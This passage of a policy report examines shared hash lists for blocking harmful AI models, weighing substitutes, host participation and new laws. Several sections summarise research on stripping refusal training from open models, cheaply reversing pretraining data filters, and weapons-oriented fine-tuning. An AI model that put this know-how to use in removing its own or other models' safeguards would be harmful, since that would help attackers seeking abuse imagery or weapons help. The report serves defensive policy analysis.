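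If hosts could check a hash without receiving the list, a leak at one company would expose much less. A host would send the hash of a new upload and receive a yes or no, and its reviewers could see the reasons for any match. But the list's managers would learn what hosts were checking, and a host might not want to send them the hash of every private upload. Large hosts would probably prefer their own copy, which is also faster for a daily rescan of millions of files.

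In either case, the criteria can be public, along with the number of entries in each category, the number of appeals and the results of audits. This information would not help anyone find a model, but it would let outsiders see whether a list that began with child abuse had grown to include political satire.

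## How much protection is left once models are remade or found elsewhere?

Even if the list had no mistakes and the hosts using it recognised every altered copy, people could still find a banned model somewhere that doesn't check the list, or make an equivalent from a base model that anyone can download. How much this matters depends on how hard those alternatives are, and on whether the harm grows with the number of users or a single user is enough to cause it.

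### Copies beyond any host

A host can check only the files that pass through its own service, not copies on private drives or peer-to-peer networks. On peer-to-peer networks, people send pieces of a file directly between computers, with no company in between to compute a hash or delete anything. A file stays available as long as somebody with a complete copy remains online. There seems to be no public count of the harmful models that people keep or trade in these ways, and a reliable count may be impossible.

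Hosts outside a scheme are easier to study. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models without safeguards by tracing how models and datasets were derived from one another. Starting from about 1,200 known examples, their software identified 11,598, and all 84 that they checked at random lacked safeguards. A third of the models had also spread to five other leading platforms. Many such platforms take models from Hugging Face, so deleting a model there might prevent future copies but would not remove existing ones.

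People had downloaded 25 of these models more than a million times each. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that never had safeguards to remove, so this category includes more than models stripped of their safeguards. Download counts include repeat downloads by the same person or program. But even if only one in a thousand downloads left a copy on somebody's disk, a model downloaded a million times would have 1,000 copies that no host could delete.

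### Remaking an adapter or a safety-stripped model

Image adapters are the easiest variants to remake. Training one of a particular person can take as little as 15 minutes, so someone who knows how might do it faster than finding the old one in an archive. If the target is a classmate, there is probably no existing adapter to download, so a list would have nothing to block.

Most people who use adapters don't seem to make them. On average, each celebrity variant on Civitai had hundreds of downloads, mostly by people who could in principle have trained their own. Collecting pictures and learning the software is a small obstacle for a hobbyist, but may be enough to stop someone who only wanted to download a finished model.

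There is less public evidence about adapters built to make child abuse images, because researchers can't legally repeat the work. Someone remaking one from scratch might need illegal pictures as well as software, but offenders who trade these models presumably have both.

Developers can make their base models less useful for this kind of abuse. Black Forest Labs had a testing company, Cinder, try nearly 4,000 prompts designed to produce child abuse images or fake intimate images. The prompts worked on the FLUX.2 models less than a tenth as often as on other popular open-weight models, and extra training before release had cut the FLUX.2 models' vulnerabilities by 77 to 98%. But the company acknowledges that the tests couldn't measure how well these safeguards would survive fine-tuning or an adapter. It expects the safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker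 needs. That is plausible, but the attacker could use an older model instead, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Safety-stripped language models take somewhat more computing power to make, but hardly more skill. Lin and colleagues call the barrier to making them "alarmingly low". They found scripts for removing the safety training on hosting sites, and they found experienced users guiding beginners on underground forums. A free tool has since reduced the work to a single command.

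Better refusal training by the original developer has not solved this. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they retrained OpenAI's own gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its performance on a general science test. They had expert knowledge and excellent equipment, but attackers can manage with much less. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, existing attempts to make safeguards resist tampering fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.)

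Banning a stripped model while its original stays online therefore only takes away the convenience of a ready-made copy. This still affects people who can't or won't remove the refusals themselves. For the very largest models, the cost of running the stripped model may be a bigger obstacle than removing its refusals.

### What weapons-related fine-tuning can add

Someone who wants help with a weapon may need more than a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that malicious users could increase an open model's harmful capabilities, and argues that testing before release should cover the changes they could feasibly make.

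In those tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to make one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

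The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to make better use of a web browser and specialist material. It beat o3, a leading closed model at the time, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about equal overall. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

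Training the model for hacking achieved little. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but the gain could be due to chance. It also failed every simulated attack on a computer network unless it received hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses that the training did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

These results were reassuring about one model in August 2025. They are weaker evidence about later models, because a better base model gives an attacker a better start. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if each added only a little. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" threshold.

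Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how capable the available base models have become. It compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 models scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

Reflection AI also gave the models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Ten of the 13 models refused at most 36% of them. For biology, a person who can't find a safety-stripped model may therefore be able to use an ordinary one, which nobody would put on a list. The test counted even wrong or incomplete answers as failures to refuse, so the answers wouldn't necessarily have helped an attacker. Over a third of the requests concerned legitimate research that someone could exploit.

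Answering questions is also much easier than making a weapon. In a small trial, Reflection AI asked 20 people without a scientific education to plan how a laboratory could reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Each had five hours and could use only their assigned model, either Beam or Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 people scored zero. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

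That seems to describe the typical participant fairly, but one of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. If the danger comes from a rare person who does unusually well, that score matters more than the median of zero, and a trial of 20 people can't show how rare such a person is. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. There was also no group working without AI, so the trial doesn't show how much either model improved on an ordinary web search.

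### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals can't release knowledge it never learned, which is the reason for filtering dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. Their software searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did about as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

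The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

This is a large improvement, but running 10,000 steps is not expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. A single run of the experiment would cost about $50 in rented computing time. Their estimate assumes that the lost performance had returned by the end of that run, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant, so the true cost may be higher. The difference hardly matters, because O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone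 able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

Both papers note that the attacker also needs suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of fairly harmless texts. Its creators had spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The main obstacle to remaking a weapons model may therefore be getting expert data, with computing power a minor expense.

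The data needed to remake some biological models is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left their other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

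The cost rose with model size. The largest model was 20 times as big as one of the smaller ones and took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation to restore. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this increase could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundred times the highest cost is only $7,900, which many small groups could afford.

The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights. These results make that a weak justification when the missing data is easy to find. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. Substitutes are also plentiful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviewed 57 leading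 biological tools and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Filtering has limits even when the data is scarce. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer dangerous questions if the prompt included a document containing the answer, as it would if the model could search the web. A safeguard added after training reduced this problem, but nothing the researchers tried withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied document. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

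Mild filtering of training data may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as they would expect from its general ability.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by training a model away from the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring the model level with an unfiltered one as they would have needed after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to a $50 attack, the computing bill would be only $1,000, but finding 20 times as much specialist text could be much harder.

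Building safeguards that survive fine-tuning remains an open problem for image generation as well as weapons knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such safeguards among its priorities for dangerous knowledge and "nudification".

### A rough estimate of what a list could achieve

A simple formula shows how these leaks limit a shared list:

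fall in access = c × r × (1 − d)

Here c is the share of downloads that go through participating hosts, r is the share of listed models that those hosts recognise, and d is the share of blocked users who find a substitute, either another copy or a remade model. Nobody has measured these shares, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose 1,000 people want a listed model and 80% of them (c = 0.8) try a participating host. The host recognises and blocks the model for 90% of those 800 (r = 0.9), or 720 people. If 40% of the 720 (d = 0.4) find a substitute, 432 people go without. Access therefore falls by 43%.

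| Case | c | r | d | Fall in access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 43% |
| Hosts recognise every copy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 48% |
| Half of downloads go elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 27% |
| Substitutes are hard to find | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 58% |
| Most blocked users find a substitute | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Nearly all blocked users find one | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 4% |

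On these assumptions, perfect recognition would add only five percentage points. Making substitutes harder to find would add three times as much.

The formula leaves out people who downloaded the model before it was listed. If they make up half of everyone who ever wants it, the overall fall is about 22%. The formula also treats c and d as independent, but they are probably linked. When a popular host joins, more downloads go through participating hosts, and blocked users have one fewer place to look.

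A 43% fall could spare many people from deepfake abuse. If each of the 1,000 users would have made fake nudes of two people, there would be 864 fewer victims. The real number would probably be lower, because the users who give up are likely to be less committed and might have targeted fewer people. That would still be a worthwhile result for a fairly cheap measure.

Now suppose that ten people are capable of using a different model to cause mass casualties, and that each independently has a 35% chance of getting it. If a list also cuts this by 43%, each person's chance falls to 20%. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one gets a copy is

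1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Without the list it would have been 99%. To bring it below 10%, the list would have to cut each person's chance to about 1%.

This example could overstate the list's protection, because capable and determined people are the most likely to find a substitute. If 95% of them do, as in the last row of the table, the chance that at least one gets a copy stays at about 98%.

It could also be too pessimistic, because the ten people's chances aren't independent. If they all relied on the same archive, they would tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 20%, the same as for each person alone.

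More importantly, getting the model may be only one of many things an attacker needs. Suppose only one in a hundred people who got a copy would carry out an attack. The list would then reduce the chance of an attack from about 3.4% to 2.0%, a cut of more than two-fifths. When other obstacles stop most attackers, making the model harder to get still prevents a similar share of attacks. The 89% figure applies when the model is the last thing attackers need.

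### Acting before release, and buying time afterwards

Every copy of a base model starts with the safeguards built into it, including copies that end up on private drives. An attacker has to undo those safeguards, whereas removing a model from participating hosts affects only the people who use them. Before release, the developer can also decide to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues put extra emphasis on how much gpt-oss would add to existing risks because so little can be done about an open model after release.

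For weapons, acting before release is therefore the better option, even though current safeguards are easy to defeat. A developer can test a harmful fine-tune of its model and withhold the model if the fine-tune gives substantial new help.

But safeguards before release do nothing about models that people already have. They can also make a model less useful to legitimate biologists, and no developer can anticipate every person whose likeness somebody might imitate. A list can cover a particular adapter once someone reports it. Removal is also more useful when the model is hard to remake. Blocking the few early copies of a variant that took months of expert work and scarce data could keep it from many people. If anyone can remake a variant in 15 minutes, blocking it mainly affects people who don't want to learn how.

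Even a temporary obstacle can be useful. If removals delayed wide access to a model that finds security flaws, software companies could use a three-month delay, for example, to find and fix the same flaws, perhaps with better models of their own. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so defenders often have a head start that a delay would extend. For biological threats, governments could use the time to expand the screening of DNA orders, another priority in the Singapore document.

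Someone who has to ask strangers for a model, or collect data to train one, may also make a mistake or attract attention that they would have avoided with a quick download.

The value of a delay depends on when the next substitute appears. If removals make a variant hard to get for six months, but someone releases an equally dangerous open model after two months, attackers have lost only two months. Developers' decisions about new releases therefore affect how long a list can delay attackers.

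## Would the hosts that matter take part?

A shared list protects people only where a company checks files against it and acts on the matches. This could happen at several points between a model's creation and its use, and different companies control those points.

| Point | Who controls it | What a match could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Hosts such as Hugging Face, Civitai and China's ModelScope | Block the file before anyone downloads it | Altered files don't match |
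| Repackaging | Redistributors and the hosts they publish on | Lead moderators from a listed model to its copies | Redistributors can hide where a copy came from |
| Search | Hosts' own search pages, Google and other search engines | Hide pages that offer a listed model | Direct links still work |
| Loading | Makers of programs that download and run models, such as Ollama | Refuse to open the file | Users can remove the check from open-source software |
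| Paid services | Companies that run customers' models on their own servers | Refuse to run the model | Users can run it at home |
| Payment | Card companies and payment processors | Refuse to serve sites that keep listed models | Little hold over sites that need no card payments |

Upload is the best of these points, because one check there protects everyone who might later download the file. Civitai already checks uploads against its internal list.

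A check on repackaging could catch some of the altered files that an upload check misses. People who compress a model often name the original on the new page so that users know what they are getting. If Hugging Face banned an original, it could look up every repository that names it as a parent and have someone review them, without needing a fingerprint. Redistributors could leave the name out, but then fewer people would find their copies.

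Search engines can lead people to material even after a site has gone. In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). For 26 members, the search index still held records from domains that had been taken down. For 22, they found pages with a link to an AI generation tool next to the member's biography or portrait.

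A check inside the program that loads a model works wherever the file came from, even a friend's hard drive. 10a Labs' survey of GitHub showed that many people also get their models through such programs.

### Five companies with different reasons to join

Hugging Face is the most important host. It has more than 3 million models, 1 million applications and 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Journalists and researchers also found thousands of adapters there that Civitai had deleted. Checking files against a list would take very little computing time, because Hugging Face already hashes its large files and scans for malware. The larger burdens would be paying people to review matches and handle appeals, and annoying developers who chose the site because it is open.

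Civitai would have less to lose, because it already keeps a list and has banned models of real people. But most of the benefit from sharing its hashes would go to other sites, so it has little commercial reason to share them. It would gain if its competitors had to follow the same rules, because a site that bans popular models when others don't can expect to lose some of its users to them.

GitHub has already joined one hash-sharing scheme. It was one of seven companies that became members of GIFCT in 2025, along with the AI developer Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Membership gives GitHub a way to recognise terrorist images, videos and texts. GIFCT also ran a working group on the threats and opportunities of AI that year, but its summary of the year mentions no plan to hash models. A list of models would probably catch fewer files on GitHub than on Hugging Face,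 because GitHub is mainly a site for code. Hashes of code would be easy to evade, but moderators can at least read a program to see what it is for.

Ollama's program mainly runs language models, so Thorn's list would be of little use to Ollama. Ollama would need a list of harmful language models, and hosts disagree much more about what should be on such a list.

Politics would make it harder to include ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. Many language models without safeguards have already spread from Hugging Face to other platforms, so a list used only by Western hosts would leave many copies online. But a Chinese host may not want to take instructions from an American charity, and Western hosts would have good reason to be wary of additions from China after the affair of the Xi Jinping voice models. Child abuse material is the most promising place to start because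 it is illegal in both China and the West.

### Hugging Face's position

Hugging Face's rules already ban most of what a narrow list would contain. They prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that they also prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

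The company doesn't enforce these rules consistently. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. It left up others advertised for the same purpose, including one whose makers said it had produced working ransomware in tests. It did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only the first.

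Some of this may reflect a difficulty with the rule, because a model without safeguards was not necessarily designed for crime. That would justify leaving up a general-purpose model that its maker calls "unrestricted", but not one whose page offers help with attacks.

Hugging Face has said more about image tools. Senator Hassan's letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) repeats two statements that the magazine WIRED had attributed to the company. The first was that Hugging Face was working to address a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted. The second was that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

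Hassan asked whether the company had tried either measure and what had prevented it. She also asked how it reviewed tools before they became public, and how it divided responsibility between itself, the people who publish Spaces and the developers of the underlying models. She set a deadline of 20 August 2026. The company does not appear to have replied publicly.

Hugging Face's technical objection is plausible, since outside developers write the Spaces and each one handles requests in its own way. But AI Forensics' prototype tests apps without monitoring every user. The objection is even weaker against a hash list, because checking stored files requires no access to prompts or outputs. Hugging Face could start checking files without first solving the harder problem of monitoring how people use Spaces.

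A new owner may change Hugging Face's incentives. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer, and had recently co-written an open letter on the importance of open weights. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run these models, so it benefits commercially from a large catalogue and a busy community. But adapters for making fake nudes of classmates add almost nothing to its sales, and a scandal about them could badly damage its reputation. Nvidia can also easily afford moderators.

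### What payment processors achieved

Civitai signed up to Thorn's voluntary principles in 2024. A year later it was still offering tens of thousands of adapters that imitated real people. This didn't break its commitment, which was limited to child sexual abuse, because most of the adapters depicted adult women.

Pressure from payment processors worked much faster. Within a few months, both Civitai and its competitor Tensor.Art had restricted models of real people, although new laws also influenced Civitai.

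Payment processors succeeded partly because they could impose a serious penalty. A site that can't take card payments may lose most of its income, while a company that neglects a voluntary commitment usually risks only bad publicity. The processors also pressured other sites, so Civitai had less reason to fear that its users would all leave for a competitor with looser rules.

Pressure from payment processors is not a good way to decide what people may publish. The processors' demands also affected legal pornography, and a developer whose model is removed as a result has no obvious way to appeal to a card company. The pressure also had little effect on the copies that the archivists hosted for free on Hugging Face. Processors would find it harder to threaten Hugging Face, because more than 200,000 companies use the site and the offending files are a tiny part of it.

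Payment processors could act more precisely by requiring sites that host image models to check uploads against an independently audited list. The processors would not have to judge individual models, and developers could appeal to the list's managers. Shultz and colleagues go further and recommend that the EU give payment providers, hosts, app stores and domain registrars a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

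### The European ban on "nudifiers"

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The ban has separate tests for providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

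An app advertised for undressing people clearly fails the first test. The seven image editors that undressed a woman when given a six-word request would probably fail the second, unless someone has since added safeguards. An image generator that refuses such requests until someone retrains it would probably pass both, because retraining is presumably a significant modification. The person who retrained it would then be responsible. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system.

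The ban less clearly covers someone who publishes only an adapter file. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital-rights blog, says in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026) that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems. But the law bans systems, and Alexandersson doubts that distributing weights alone necessarily counts as providing one.

It is even less clear whether the ban covers hosts. The regulation's explanation of the ban mentions only providers and deployers. The AI Act as a whole also covers importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, but a site that stores other people's files does not fit neatly into any of these roles. Before the ban took effect, Stan (2026) similarly pointed out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*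 that it was aimed at apps, while many of the tools were on Hugging Face. The European Commission could still settle the question in its guidelines, which are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content. Hosts can become liable if they know about such content and leave it up. This may be the most practical way to make Hugging Face remove a banned model, but somebody has to find and report each one. The law's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it seems to fall below this threshold, although visitors without accounts might count too.

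So far the Commission has concentrated on larger companies. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission named no model host, although France's children's commissioner had referred Hugging Face to it in July. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that the commissioner also referred the company to the French media regulator and to Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content.

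The maximum fine under the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two applies. A nudifier site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of doing business. If the authorities decided that Hugging Face was a provider and too large for the lower limit, it could face a fine of up to €35 million. That would seriously threaten a company that, according to Transformer, had only just passed $100 million in annual revenue in June. Once Nvidia owns the company, authorities might base the 7% on Nvidia's much larger turnover.

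Enforcement is mostly up to national authorities, and some aren't ready. Just before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online on the first day. One day is too short to judge the law, but the sites' operators had known the date for months.

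### Britain, the United States and Australia

In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. These rules help victims get images removed but don't address the models used to make them. Transformer found in June 2026 that neither the United States nor Britain had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making such images.

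Britain had passed a law against distributing AI models made for child abuse, but it had not yet taken effect. The law could affect hosts, because much of what they do is distribute files, although a court might decide that only the uploader is the distributor. Once the related offence of possessing such a model applies, a host that kept one after someone reported it would be taking an obvious legal risk.

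Britain already uses regulation to make companies match hashes. In its codes of practice, Ofcom tells many large or high-risk services to check uploads for known child abuse images. This measure is a useful precedent, but it applies to images, so a service can comply without checking any models.

Australia regulates hosts most directly. Its online safety standards have a category for platforms that distribute AI models, and give those platforms duties concerning child abuse material and other very serious material. This may help explain why Hugging Face changed its terms after warnings from Australia, but had mostly removed individual files after complaints from journalists.

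| Law | Status | Maker of a harmful model | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudifiers | Applied from 2 December 2026 | Covered, with some doubt about weights alone | Not clearly covered | Covered if making banned material is the purpose |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Not covered | Must deal with reports of illegal content | Not covered |
| British offences on tools | Passed in April 2026; child abuse offence not in force by late August | Covered | Possibly covered | Covered for possessing child abuse models |
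| US Take It Down Act | In force | Not covered | Must remove images, but not models | Covered for publishing images |
| Australian online safety standards | In force | Mainly covered through hosts' terms | Covered | Mainly covered through hosts' terms |

None of the European, British or American laws in the table explicitly requires a host to check models against a shared list, but they could make joining a list more attractive. A host that might be liable once it knows about a banned model has a reason to find such models early, and it could cite its use of the list as evidence that it took reasonable precautions. The laws could also discourage hosts from joining, because a match would give a host the knowledge that might make it liable.

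### What missing members might cost

Efforts to remove child abuse images give a rough idea of how much gaps in a network can matter. INHOPE is an association of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that pass on reports of such images so companies or the police can act. In 2025, its members traced suspected material to 84 countries, many of which had no member hotline. According to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*, having a local member cuts removal times from up to 41 days to as little as 1.4 days.

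For a model that ten people download each day, that would be the difference between 14 downloads and 410.

The comparison doesn't prove that membership causes faster removal. Countries with a hotline probably also tend to have better-funded police and more cooperative hosting companies. The wording "up to" and "as little as" suggests that INHOPE is comparing a very slow case with a very fast one. In the same report, 69% of removals took more than seven days. Even if the rest had been instant, the average would be at least 4.8 days, so 1.4 days can't be typical of all removals. INHOPE adds that staff record removal times by hand and treat recording them as a low priority, so removals may be faster than the records suggest.

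INHOPE membership doesn't keep the material out of a country either. The Netherlands has two INHOPE hotlines, but it hosted 43% of suspected material in 2025. INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) describes site operators who keep archives and relaunch in another country straight after a removal, much as the owner of Kiwi Farms did.

Some companies, as well as some countries, would not take part in a hash list. Hugging Face's absence would do the most harm, because it hosts so many of the known copies. Small hosts could matter too, as the video site Streamable did after the Buffalo shooting. Members could reduce this risk by sharing the web addresses of banned models along with their hashes, so that search engines and social networks could stop sending people to hosts that refuse to join.
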